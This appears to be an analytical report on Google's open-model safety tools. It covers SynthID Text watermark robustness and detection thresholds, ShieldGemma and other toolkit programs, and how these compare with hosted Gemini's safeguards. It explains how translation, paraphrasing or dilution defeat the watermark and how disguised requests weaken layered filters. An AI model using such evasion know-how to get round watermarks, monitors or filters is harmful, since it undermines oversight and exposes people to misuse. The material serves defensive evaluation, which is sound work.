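| 20% | 33% | 9.3 times |
| 50% | 3% | about 1,000 times |

Edits in one place damage the watermark less than edits spread through the text. A pupil who rewrites the opening paragraph of an essay leaves the watermark in the other paragraphs intact.

A strong watermark can survive moderate editing. He and colleagues edited text generated at a temperature of 1.0, which allows enough variation in word choice for a strong watermark, and again set the false positive rate at 1%.

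| Edit | 10% of words | 20% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words (250 tokens) | 97.1% caught | 94.0% caught |
| Replacing words with synonyms (300 tokens) | 97.7% caught | 94.5% caught |

These results are consistent with the calculation above, because a third of a very strong signal can still be enough to detect the watermark. At a temperature of 0.3, the margin for detection would be much smaller.

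Paraphrasing does more damage because it changes both the words and their order, so few runs of five tokens survive. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found that detection accuracy fell sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation. Translation does the most damage because it replaces practically every token. If a pupil has the chatbot write in English and then translates the answer into Spanish with another program, the scores are random. Translating it back into English restores the watermark only where whole phrases return unchanged.

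The same paper proposes a remedy called SynGuard, which combines SynthID Text with a second watermark tied to the meaning of the text. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so some of this second signal should survive. Sander and colleagues point out that such methods need an additional model to represent meaning, which makes them harder to run in a product.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID Text, like similar watermarks, is also vulnerable to people who deliberately remove it or forge it in other text.

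### A few marked paragraphs in a long document

People often paste some chatbot text into a document they mostly wrote themselves. Suppose a pupil pastes in 400 tokens from the homework chatbot, with an average score of 0.53 over 30 layers. Scored alone, these tokens are 6.6 standard errors above 0.5, well over the 2.33 needed for a 1% false positive rate. Scored as part of a 4,000-token essay, they raise the average to only about 0.503, which is 2.1 standard errors above 0.5, so the detector misses the watermark even though the pasted text is unchanged.

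Sander and colleagues found much the same. They placed 400 watermarked tokens inside ordinary Wikipedia text. Detectors that score the whole document at once could no longer detect the watermark at the 1% level when the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Their own detector, which searches for the highest-scoring stretches, still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens. It did less well when they split the 400 tokens into five pieces and scattered them through a document of 8,000 tokens.

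A teacher could also check each paragraph separately, but this gives an honest essay more chances to be wrongly flagged. With 20 paragraphs and a 1% false positive rate for each, about 18% of honest essays would have at least one flagged paragraph. To keep the false positive rate for the whole essay near 1%, the teacher would need a rate of about 0.05% per paragraph, and the detector would then miss more of the pasted text.

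### Which detector is fit for an accusation?

Google offers three ways to score text for the watermark, which are a plain average, a weighted average and a Bayesian score. The weighted average usually works better than the plain one. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports that it detects more watermarked text at the same false positive rate. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) confirmed this advantage for the standard design, which has one scoring function. The plain average did better with two scoring functions, possibly because the signal then fades less from layer to layer.

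Dathathri and colleagues got better detection from the Bayesian score, but Sander and colleagues refuse to use it. Their main objection is that they see no principled way to choose a threshold that guarantees, for example, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. They consider such a guarantee essential for any legal or regulatory use.

The two averages allow such a guarantee because their thresholds follow from the statistics of coin tosses. Dathathri and colleagues offer versions of both that give a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high by chance.

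Sander and colleagues have three further objections:

- In their experience, the trained detector did much worse on kinds of text it had not seen, so each new use would require retraining.
- Its scores are not p-values, so there is no valid way to correct them when someone checks many passages of one document.
- Outsiders cannot easily audit a trained classifier, which matters if a verdict has legal consequences.

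They add that the detector is not open source and that they could not reproduce its published performance. The first claim is wrong or out of date, since Google DeepMind's public repository includes code for all three scores. Meta also has an interest in the comparison because it is promoting its own watermark.

The worry about false positives applies to how Dathathri and colleagues set their thresholds. They measured the false positive rate on human answers to 10,000 questions. The threshold for a 1% rate depends on the 100 or so highest-scoring answers, which is a reasonable number, but the threshold for a rate of one in 10,000 would depend on a single answer.

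Yet the claim that no guarantee is possible seems too strong. The Bayesian score, like the others, uses only the 0s and 1s that the key assigns to the text. For unmarked text these are effectively random, whatever its author or subject. A developer could therefore run the trained detector on millions of random strings of 0s and 1s, each the same length as the text being tested, and pick the threshold that only one in 10,000 exceeds. It would still be uncertain how much watermarked text the detector would catch on an unfamiliar subject, but its false positive rate would be about as well founded as that of the weighted average. Both false positive rates would still depend on leaving out repeated phrases.

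Until someone does this work, the weighted average with a p-value is better for deciding whether to accuse a pupil, because a school can explain and check it. The Bayesian score suits tasks where an occasional mistake matters less, such as estimating how much of a website's text came from a particular chatbot.

Even a guaranteed false positive rate of 1% may be too high for accusing students. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays came from the homework chatbot and the detector catches 39% of them. It would flag about 20 of the 50, along with 9 or 10 of the 950 essays that students wrote themselves, so roughly one accusation in three would be false.

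### What can someone without the key check?

Detection requires the watermarking key, which the person who wants to check a text often does not have.

| Where the text came from | Who can look for a SynthID Text watermark |
|---|---|
| Gemma, with the watermark on | The deployer who holds the key |
| Gemma, with the watermark off | Nobody, because there is nothing to find |
| Gemini | Google |
| Another company's model | That company, if it uses such a watermark |

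Developers can therefore use Google's open detector only to check whether a text contains the pattern of a key they already have. A school that runs its own Gemma chatbot could use it to recognise that chatbot's answers, but not answers from Gemini or from a pupil's private copy of Gemma. Those answers score about 0.5 under the school's key, as does a pupil's own writing.

Finding no watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, even when pupils could only have used the school's chatbot. If that chatbot wrote half of 1,000 essays, a detector with a recall of 39% and a false positive rate of 1% would find no watermark in 800 of them. The chatbot would have written 305 of those 800, or 38%. The evidence is even weaker when pupils can choose among many chatbots.

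A deployer could let outsiders check texts while keeping the key secret by running the detector as a service that accepts a text and returns a verdict. Anyone who tried ten companies' services on one essay would have the same problem as the teacher with 20 paragraphs, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

Some methods can identify machine text without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues describe classifiers that look for statistical differences between human and machine writing. These need no key and can cover many models, but their accuracy is inconsistent and they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A service can also store everything its model writes and search the records for a match. For a single school chatbot this would be simple and quite reliable, but it would mean keeping every pupil's conversations.

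### Does text from the Gemini API have a watermark?

Google put SynthID Text into the Gemini app in 2024, but developers who get text from Gemini through the API struggled to find out whether that text was watermarked too. In 2026 the developer of a small game in the EU, who needed an answer for an EU AI Act compliance file, started a thread on Google's developer forum called *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer had already searched Google's documentation. One page mentioned text watermarking only for the Gemini app and website, the page for developers described it as something they could add to their own models, and the model card for the version in question did not mention it.

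Google first replied that text from the API had no watermark or other machine-readable signal of its origin, and that Google had no plans to add one. Another user then asked whether the same applied to two of Google's other developer products, AI Studio and Antigravity. The respondent checked with colleagues, apologised, and wrote that text from the API "IS actually SynthID-watermarked", as is text from the other two products. A later post dates this correction to 19 August.

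After the correction, developers asked when Google had started watermarking, which models this covered, and whether it included structured output such as JSON, a rigid format that programs use to exchange data. A company that runs a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain complained that the replies contradicted each other and asked for written confirmation.

Google is more careful in its most recent reply than in the first two. It describes SynthID as covering several types of output from its models, but does not say plainly whether this includes the text models developers had listed. Google does not publish when it turned on the watermark for each model. In the reply, it refers developers to a Google Cloud resource centre on trust and transparency for official documentation and warns that forum replies are not legal advice.

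No public or self-service tool can check text from the Gemini API for a watermark. Google's SynthID Detector website accepts only images, video and audio, and the open-source text detector works only for people who run their own models with their own keys. Google Cloud is testing an image detection service with selected customers and is developing a version for text, but it has not given a release date for the text version.

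Developers therefore have to take Google's word that their text is watermarked. They can't test whether the watermark can be detected in short lines of game dialogue, or in JSON, where the format determines many of the tokens.

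## What else is in the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit?

Apart from ShieldGemma and SynthID Text, the toolkit's four stages are mostly written advice, plus a few programs for improving and testing a chatbot. One reason for the project, according to Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), is that many safety tools are designed for models with restricted access and extra controls such as query filters.

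| Stage | Written guidance | Software and services |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a policy | Sample policies, advice on documentation and security | None |
| Adjusting the model | Advice on prompts and fine-tuning | Model Alignment, Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) |
| Evaluating it | Kinds of test, public datasets, attack methods | LLM Comparator |
| Adding protections | Advice on thresholds, bias and blocked messages | ShieldGemma, SynthID Text, a tutorial for training a small classifier, three services on Google's servers |

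Google does not list Gemma Scope, its research tool for the models' inner workings, on the toolkit's home page.

A developer at an online pharmacy might be building a customer-service assistant on Gemma 4 to answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns. The developer runs it on the pharmacy's own server because customers mention their illnesses and medicines.

### Which harms count?

The first stage is to write a policy on what the assistant must not produce. Google offers seven sample policies for developers to adapt. They cover personal information, hate speech, harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, harmful goods and services, and malicious content such as phishing.

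Two of the seven would cause trouble if the pharmacy copied them. One forbids helping people get potentially harmful goods, and its examples include pharmaceuticals, which the pharmacy sells. The other forbids reciting a private person's email address, but a customer may need to know which address a receipt went to.

None of the samples clearly covers bad medical advice, probably the most serious risk here. The dangerous content policy forbids advice on harming oneself or others, but an assistant could mistakenly tell someone to double a dose in advice meant to help. The developer therefore has to add a rule, perhaps one that lets the assistant quote a medicine's leaflet but not recommend any other dose.

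Google recommends very detailed policies with exceptions and examples. The people who label training data and judge test answers later work from the same text, and they will disagree if the rules are vague. The guidance also suggests telling customers that they are talking to an AI, publishing a description of the system and giving people a way to report problems.

### Rewriting the prompt

The next stage is to make the model follow the policy. Google says developers need to decide what this means for their product, and it describes two methods. A prompt template adds standing instructions to every conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and usually gives firmer control, especially against people who try to trick it.

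Model Alignment helps with the template. It takes a prompt, the model's answer and a comment in plain language, and returns a rewritten prompt. In an example from *Model Alignment*, the documentation by Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, a user asks for three uses for scissors, and the model suggests cutting paper, cloth and hair. The user objects that none of these is creative. The software turns the objection into the principle "Include at least one creative use for the item" and adds it to the prompt. The next answer includes making paper snowflakes.

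The pharmacy's developer could object in the same way when the assistant recommends a dose. The software can also rewrite the prompt directly, without first writing a principle, which takes one call to a language model instead of two. But the longer method produces a list of principles that a pharmacist can read and correct. Either method can run with a local copy of Gemma, so customers' messages can stay on the pharmacy's server.

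A template change that fixes one conversation can make others worse, so Google advises developers to test a template on examples they did not use to write it.

The library can also write a classification rule from labelled examples. It tests a rule, drafts new versions based on a few of its mistakes, and keeps the best. In PAIR's example, the resulting rule is a sentence defining hateful comments. A developer who struggles to word a policy for ShieldGemma might use such a sentence as a first draft.

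### Which part of the prompt caused the answer?

As a prompt grows, it gets harder to tell which instruction produced a bad answer. LIT's sequence salience feature helps with this. The developer enters a prompt and selects part of the model's answer, or types in an answer the model should have given. LIT then highlights the parts of the prompt that most influenced the selected text.

To do this, LIT measures how much the probability of the selected text changes when the model's numerical representation of each token in the prompt changes slightly. It can combine the token scores by word, sentence or paragraph. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024), Tenney, Mullins and colleagues apply this method to prompts that contain worked examples, lists of principles or instructions to reason step by step.

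For instance, the assistant might tell customers that they can return opened medicines within 30 days. The developer selects that sentence, and LIT highlights a paragraph about returning cosmetics. An influential passage is not always the one that needs changing, so the developer can check by editing the paragraph in LIT and running the prompt again.

Open weights help here because the calculation needs access to the model's internals. LIT can also connect to Gemini, but Mullins notes that this connection only generates text. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* also recommends the tool for legal and policy staff, who may recognise problems that an engineer would miss.

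### When a better prompt is not enough

The toolkit provides advice and sample data for two methods of fine-tuning. The first trains the model on risky requests paired with safe answers. The second trains another model to score answers, using pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and then uses those scores to train the original model.

Google's example of the second kind starts with a request for a program that gives the lethal dose of any ingredient for a 140-pound person. One answer refuses and explains why, and the other asks which ingredient the user is interested in. Google marks the refusal as better.

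That is sensible for a general chatbot, but a pharmacy's assistant could learn the wrong behaviour from it. A parent who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a toddler may have an emergency and needs a poison helpline immediately. The developer would have to write examples that show this difference. Google warns that what is safe in one product may be unsafe in another, and that too much tuning can damage a model's other abilities. It suggests using filters if more tuning doesn't help.

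### Comparing two versions

Google recommends four kinds of safety test, based on its work on Gemini: regular tests during development, formal tests by a separate group, simulated attacks by specialists, and tests by outside experts. A small pharmacy can run the first kind itself but would have to pay for most of the rest.

Google also lists 11 public datasets for testing, all from 2022 or earlier. They cover stereotypes, toxic language and factual accuracy, so they won't show whether the assistant follows a rule about doses. Google warns that capable models can score close to 99% on such tests, which leaves little room to measure progress. It tells developers to write their own test questions too.

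These should include both open and disguised requests for forbidden content. Google's example of a disguised request comes from a supposed cave researcher who needs a strong explosive for excavation work. The pharmacy might test a request from a customer who claims to be a nurse and asks how to exceed the dose on the leaflet.

Once the developer has a set of questions, LLM Comparator can show how two versions of the assistant differ, such as the one with the old prompt and the one with the new. The web app takes in a file with each question, both answers and a score between −1.5 and 1.5. A positive score means that the first answer is better. PAIR's *LLM Comparator* describes a companion library that produces this file in three steps:

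1. A language model acts as judge and compares each pair of answers, six times by default, giving a verdict and an explanation each time.
2. A language model condenses the explanations into short points.
3. The software groups similar points, by default into eight clusters, and labels each cluster.

The judge scores each question repeatedly because its scores vary and can depend on which answer comes first. If its six scores for one question were 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the average would be 0.5, a modest preference for the first answer. The app then shows the scores for each type of question, the judge's main reasons and patterns in the wording.

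In PAIR's demonstration, which compares Gemma 1.1 with Gemma 1.0, the judge scored the newer model higher, based mostly on how much detail the answers contained. That would be a poor standard for the pharmacy, because its policy might forbid detailed answers about doses. The developer can replace the judge's instructions with the pharmacy's policy. Even then, the score only compares the two answers, so two equally dangerous ones would tie at 0. The developer therefore also needs to check each answer against the policy.

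By default, the library sends the questions and answers to models on Google's cloud. To keep them in-house, the developer has to write a connection to a local model.

### A small classifier for one rule

ShieldGemma's standard policies do not cover advice on doses. The developer could write a new policy for it, or use a method that Google calls agile classifiers to train a separate classifier on a few hundred labelled examples. This produces a version of Gemma that sorts text according to one rule. Training is quick because it adjusts only a small number of parameters.

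Google's *Agile Classifiers* reports results on ETHOS, a set of 998 YouTube and Reddit comments labelled for hate speech. Training on 800 comments instead of 200 raised F1 from 0.80 to about 0.84 and ROC-AUC from 0.78 to 0.88. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful comment above a random harmless one. Training on 800 comments left at most 198 for testing, so chance could easily shift these scores by a few hundredths.

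Hoffmann, one of the method's inventors, says in slides about it that about 80 examples can be enough and that anyone can build such a classifier in a few hours. Testing it properly takes longer, because a small test set gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the pharmacy's classifier catches 32 of 40 risky test messages, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

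Google also warns about bias. Its Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, at first gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain groups, because many of the training comments that named those groups were insulting. The pharmacy's classifier could likewise flag every message that mentions morphine if most of the training messages that mentioned it were risky.

### The threshold and the flagged message

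Google lets the developer choose the threshold, and the right choice depends partly on what the software does with a flagged message. Say the pharmacy gets 10,000 messages a month, 20 of which ask for risky dosing advice.

| Threshold | Risky messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 20 | 300 |
| High | 12 of 20 | 30 |

If a pharmacist reviews the flagged messages, the low threshold produces about 11 a day, which one person could handle. If the system refuses flagged messages automatically instead, at the low threshold it turns away 300 people with harmless questions. The developer should therefore decide what happens to flagged messages before setting the threshold.

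The toolkit gives little guidance on that decision. It notes that a blocked answer leaves the user with nothing, and that most chatbots show a standard apology instead. Google's safety guidance for the Gemini API, which is separate from the toolkit, offers more. For flagged answers, it suggests showing an error message, using a prepared reply, or trying again, since the same prompt can produce a safe answer the next time. It also suggests giving each user an ID and limiting how many requests they can send.

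Generating a second answer helps less when SynthID Text is on, because the watermark makes answers to the same prompt more alike. An apology would also be a very bad reply to the parent of the toddler, so the pharmacy needs a prepared message with an emergency number and a quick way to reach a person.

The toolkit also lists three filters that run on Google's servers: Perspective API, Checks AI Safety (which tests products against content policies) and a text moderation service. Developers who use these don't have to run a classifier themselves, but they do have to send their customers' messages to Google.

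### Which tools does Google still maintain?

| Tool | Latest activity on record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Comparator | Code change in February 2025 | Archived in February 2026 |
| LIT | Release in December 2024, repository update in February 2026 | Not archived |
| Model Alignment | Four code changes in total | Not archived as of April 2026 |
| Agile classifier tutorial | Update in September 2024 | Available |
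| Perspective API | Closure notice | Closes on 31 December 2026 |

The code for PAIR's *LLM Comparator* has been read-only since 12 February 2026. Developers can still download it, but they can no longer report faults to PAIR or contribute connections to other models. The library never got past version 0.1, and its default judge is a first-generation Gemini model, so anyone using it now will probably need to choose a newer judge. *LLM Comparator* was the only program in the toolkit's evaluation stage.

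LIT is only slightly better maintained than LLM Comparator. PAIR updated LIT's repository eight days after archiving LLM Comparator, and *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes the project as "under active development by a small team". But as of late 2026, the latest packaged release is still Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024). PAIR says neither tool is an official Google product, even though Google recommends both in its toolkit.

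The tutorials also use older Gemma models. Google's example for Model Alignment uses Gemma 2, and its *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* uses the first generation. The methods should carry over to Gemma 4, but the developer may have to adapt the code.

Perspective API is the only one of these tools with a closing date. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end after 2026 and that users will get no direct help moving to another. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research on language and AI. The closure also affects the toolkit's evaluation advice, because researchers normally use Perspective to score answers to RealToxicityPrompts, one of the 11 datasets on Google's list. A developer who runs that test in 2027 will need another way to score the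 answers, and the new scores won't be directly comparable with the published ones.

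## Which safeguards of a hosted model can these tools replace?

A careful Gemma deployer can rebuild most of a hosted model's filtering and watermark the text its product generates. It can also monitor use, ban users, and fix or withdraw the model, but only within that product. Anyone running their own copy of Gemma can leave out all of these protections.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google opened to the public in October 2026, is a good comparison. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately covers safeguards that work while the model answers, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and trusted access for selected users.

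| Protection | Who controls it on hosted Gemini | What a Gemma deployer can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Google, with some settings left to the customer | Most of it |
| Abuse monitoring | Google | Only for its own users |
| Closing accounts | Google | Only on its own service |
| Repair | Google | Only in its own copy |
| Withdrawal | Google | Only of its own copy |
| Watermarking by default | Google | All of it, for its own text |

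The deployer makes every decision in the last column, including the decision to do nothing.

### Filters

Google uses several layers of safeguards for its hosted models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes safety filters and extra instructions that steer the model away from harmful content in certain situations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the approach for the newest model. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that model has three real-time defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions. Software analyses each request together with the conversation so far, internal components look for dangerous requests that seem harmless, and a system that continuously monitors the model's reasoning can end a conversation that turns harmful.

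ShieldGemma can check a single request much as a hosted filter would, although its accuracy was often poor in tests by other groups. It is weaker on whole conversations because its standard prompt covers a single exchange. Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, so a deployer's software could read that text and stop the model early. However, Google has not trained ShieldGemma on such reasoning.

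The internal components are harder to copy. The description suggests that they use the model's own calculations. If so, Gemma deployers have one advantage over Google's Gemini customers, because only the deployers can inspect their model's calculations. The toolkit doesn't include a finished detector of this kind, but a team with research skills could build one from the open weights.

Agents act on a user's behalf as well as write text, so their actions need checks too. In its Chrome browser, Google has a separate model review each action that Gemini proposes and veto those that don't match what the user asked for. A person must also confirm purchases and social media posts. A deployer can require confirmation with a few lines of code, but ShieldGemma judges text and images, and Google offers no version that judges actions.

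Customers of a hosted model also control some of its filtering. Google Cloud lets Gemini customers set thresholds for common types of harm and write instructions about topics to avoid, but it keeps another set of filters that they cannot configure. A school that finds ShieldGemma annoying, by contrast, can switch it off entirely.

### Monitoring and closing accounts

Google monitors its consumer products with automated systems and human reviewers. It lists user feedback, logs, social media and reports from trusted partners among its sources. According to Google's *Responsibility & Safety*, reviewers from several disciplines look at flagged content and handle the more nuanced cases.

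ShieldGemma can produce the flags, but the deployer has to supply the logs, the reviewers and the user accounts. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful messages, its mistakes are independent, and a pupil tries five wordings of the same forbidden request on the homework chatbot. The chance that at least one gets past the filter is 67%. If the school closed the account after three flags, that chance would fall to 49%. The school would still need reviewers, because a classifier alone is a poor basis for closing accounts.

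The same rule would also catch many pupils who send only harmless messages. At a false positive rate of 4%, a pupil who sends 100 harmless messages has a 77% chance of getting at least three flags. The school therefore needs someone to read the flagged messages before it closes any account.

A deployer also sees much less than Google does. If someone sends one suspicious question to each of 20 Gemma chatbots run by different deployers, each deployer sees only one odd message. If the same person sent all 20 questions to Gemini from one account, Google could see the pattern.

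Users also lose more when Google suspends them. According to ConductAtlas' reading in *Google Gemini · Gemini Apps Terms of Service*, Google can suspend the account of a user who tries to bypass Gemini's safety filters, which cuts off every service tied to that account. A pupil banned from the school's homework chatbot loses only the chatbot. However, the school knows its pupils by name and can call their parents, which may work better than anything Google could do to an anonymous user.

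Google can also release a hosted model in stages. Punto Informatico reports that for about two weeks before the general launch, only members of Google's Fairwind Program could use Gemini 4 Argon. A Gemma deployer could open a risky feature to trusted users first. Google could share Gemma weights with a few partners before publishing them, but after publication it can no longer limit them to a chosen group.

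### Repair and withdrawal

Google looks for faults on a scale that few deployers could match. It says one of its specialist teams attacked Google's own products in more than 350 exercises completed in 2025. When a team finds an attack that works on a hosted model, Google can change the filters or the model for every user at once.

A deployer who discovers the same trick can partly fix it within hours. ShieldGemma takes its policy as ordinary text, so the school can add a sentence to the policy and use it that day. The school can also lower the threshold or block certain words. Word lists are the crudest of these fixes, and according to guidance hosted by Apidog, they can target a group that commonly uses the listed words.

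These changes repair the product around the model, but fixing a fault in Gemma itself requires new weights, either from Google or from the deployer's own fine-tuning. A school that had already fine-tuned Gemma would have to learn of the fault, repeat its fine-tuning on Google's corrected version, and test the result again.

The safety tools need repairs too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 cards dated 2026 in the main Gemini group, while the cards for the two ShieldGemma versions date from February and June 2025. These dates reflect changes to documentation, so they are only rough evidence of how much attention each product gets. Still, anyone who relies on ShieldGemma will probably have to do most of the upkeep.

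A deployer that keeps the model on its own server can withdraw it by turning the server off. Withdrawal is much harder once the model runs on users' devices. Google advertises the two smallest Gemma 4 models as able to run completely offline on phones. If the school put one of them into an app, it could no longer see what pupils asked, and it could not switch off the model on a phone that never went online, just as Google cannot monitor or switch off the school's copy.

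Some deployers choose open weights because nobody can withdraw them. A hospital that has spent a year testing one version of Gemma, for example, doesn't want an outside company to replace it suddenly. But if Google can't withdraw the hospital's model, it also can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Watermarking by default

SynthID Text comes closest to fully replacing a hosted model's safeguard. A deployer can turn it on for every answer, and the product's users can't turn it off, just as Gemini's users can't.

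SynthID Text is a less complete replacement for someone who finds a suspicious text and wants to know where it came from. Google holds the watermarking keys for Gemini, but 1,000 Gemma deployers would each have their own. Even if they all agreed to check a text, detectors with a 1% false positive rate would produce, on average, about ten false matches for a text written by a person. Dathathri and colleagues point out that generative watermarks depend on coordination between everyone who runs a text-generating service, which Google has within Gemini but cannot impose on Gemma deployers.

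### A careful deployer with a hostile user

Suppose a pupil wants the homework chatbot to explain how to build a pipe bomb. The chatbot runs on the school's server, so the pupil can send messages but cannot change the software. The school checks each question with ShieldGemma, relies on Gemma's training to refuse harmful questions that ShieldGemma misses, and checks the answer before showing it.

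Suppose the question filter catches 80% of harmful requests, Gemma refuses 90% of the rest, and the answer filter catches 80% of the harmful answers. If these layers failed independently, only 0.4% of harmful requests would succeed (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2). But cleverly disguising a request could weaken all three layers at once. If it cut the rates to 40%, 50% and 40%, 18% of requests would succeed (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6).

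The tools are useful in both versions of the example. Without ShieldGemma, 10% of the plain requests and half of the disguised ones would get an answer. The protection works because the person who wants to get past the filter doesn't control it, which is also true of a hosted model.

### A careless deployer

Suppose a small company builds a companionship app on Gemma 4 over a few weeks. Its staff mean no harm, but none of them has read the toolkit. Some of the app's users are children or people in distress, and it has no filter, no watermark and no way to report a problem.

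ShieldGemma could have helped these users as much as it helps the school, but the company never installed it. On hosted Gemini, Google's fixed filters would have applied automatically. This app's only automatic protection is the behaviour that Google trained into Gemma.

The value of the tools in such cases depends almost entirely on how many developers install them. Google could raise that number by making the tools easier to install, or by persuading the makers of popular software for running models to turn them on by default, since a careless company would probably not turn them off.

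### Someone who runs the weights to misuse them

A fraudster who downloads Gemma to write phishing emails is both the deployer and the user. ShieldGemma would flag the fraudster's own requests back to them, and SynthID Text would mark the emails with a key that only they knew. The fraudster has no reason to install either tool, and leaving them out takes no skill.

Dathathri and colleagues, who built the watermark, say the same about their own tool. They write that with open-source models, "enforcing watermarking on these models deployed in a decentralized manner is difficult", which understates the problem for a copy on the fraudster's own laptop.

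The targets can still defend themselves. An email provider could run ShieldGemma or a better-suited classifier on incoming messages, whether a model or a person wrote them. But this is ordinary spam filtering, and it would work the same way if Google had never released Gemma.

### Could optional tools be enough anyway?

Someone who thinks Google's approach is adequate doesn't have to deny any of this. They could argue that the fraudster is a rare case and that the tools deal with most of the rest. The argument needs three premises:

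1. Most people use Gemma through a product that someone else runs.
2. Free tools make it cheap for whoever runs that product to protect it.
3. Gemma models are too weak for the remaining misuse to add much risk.

If all three hold, optional tools and limited models together could come close to the safety of a hosted service.

The assumption that most use passes through deployers is plausible for businesses, schools and apps, but nobody can measure it because Google can't see private use. Gemma 4 also suits personal use, since some versions run on a phone or laptop.

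Even if the premise is true of requests in general, it may be false of the ones that matter. The share of harmful requests that the tools stop is roughly

share stopped = d × u × r

where d is the share of harmful requests that pass through deployers, u is the share of those that reach a deployer with a filter, and r is the filter's recall. On a hosted service, d and u are both 1. With a recall of 80%, a hosted filter stops 80% of harmful requests. If 90% of harmful requests to Gemma go through deployers and half of those meet a filter, the tools stop 36%. For the most serious requests, d could be far lower, because people planning serious crimes have good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs. If only 20% of those requests pass through deployers, the tools stop 8%.

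**The tools make protection cheaper**, because downloading a classifier costs far less than training one from nothing. Running it still takes computation, which can be roughly estimated by multiplying each model's parameters by the tokens it processes. If ShieldGemma 2B checks a 200-token question and a 300-token answer against four policies, with about 150 tokens of instructions per check, it processes about 4,000 tokens, while the chatbot processes only 500.

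These checks increase computation by about half for the 31B version of Gemma 4. For the smallest version, which has 2.3 billion effective parameters, they take about seven times as much computation as the answer. The added delay would be proportionally smaller, since a model processes text faster than it generates it, but a phone would also have to hold a second model in memory. The tools add the least computing load, relative to the product, for large deployers with their own servers.

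Even when the tools cost little, deployers also need a reason to use them. A deployer who runs a filter pays for the computing and loses customers whom it wrongly blocks, while the people hurt by a harmful answer are often strangers to the deployer. A school has strong reasons of its own to protect its pupils, but an anonymous app developer has fewer reasons to protect its users.

**Small models add little risk.** The argument depends most on this premise, because it is the only one that covers the fraudster. It is more convincing for some harms than for others. A model that knows little advanced biology is of little use to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, but a phishing email or a campaign of abuse against a classmate needs only fluent writing, which small models have been able to produce for years.

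The premise also gets weaker with each generation of Gemma. Google DeepMind reports these results for its largest Gemma 3 model, without extended reasoning, and for the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
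| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 110 | 633 | 2150 |

The phone-sized Gemma 4 model matches or beats the largest model of the previous generation on all three tests, so small size is no longer a good reason to assume that a model is weak. However, none of these tests measures danger directly, and a model can be good at science exams without being much help to a terrorist.

A determined person can skip these tools, but defenders of the tools can point out that people also jailbreak hosted models. Each attempt on a hosted model, however, takes effort, leaves a record and may get the user's account closed. With downloaded weights, a person can make a thousand attempts in private.

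The other reply is that the fraudster could use a different open model. That may well be right, and it is a serious argument for releasing Gemma, but it doesn't help the case for the tools. If Gemma adds little risk because similar models are already available, it would add just as little without ShieldGemma.

The argument that these tools can replace a hosted model's safeguards is therefore fairly strong for everyday harms in products with a responsible deployer, but it fails for deliberate misuse, where the risk depends entirely on what the model can do.

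### What does Google's own framework count?

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's rules for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Google published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026, 15 days after it released Gemma 4. The document therefore shows how Google now reasons about releases like Gemma 4, but not exactly which rules it applied to that one.

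Google treats a model that reaches none of these levels as an acceptable risk because "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. The framework does not make such a model's release depend on whether deployers install safeguards such as ShieldGemma.

Google sets two conditions for a model that reaches a level for misuse. Its deployment safeguards must bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, and its security must be good enough to protect the weights from theft. Google can waive the security condition if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, which makes sense because there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download. The waiver doesn't cover deployment safeguards, so an open model would still have to meet that condition.

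It would be hard for these tools to replace a hosted model's safeguards. Google's examples of safeguards are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, finding and fixing jailbreaks, user verification and rewards for people who report faults. Only the safety training automatically stays with a downloaded model. The list doesn't include ShieldGemma, SynthID Text or any other tool for outside deployers to install. Google also considers how likely it is that someone will circumvent or deactivate a safeguard, and an optional classifier is inactive until a deployer installs it. Google warns in its framework that publishing weights may allow the "removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

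Google also considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are, which could still favour an open release. If a competitor has already published an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is the "someone else's model" argument again, and it too does not depend on the tools.

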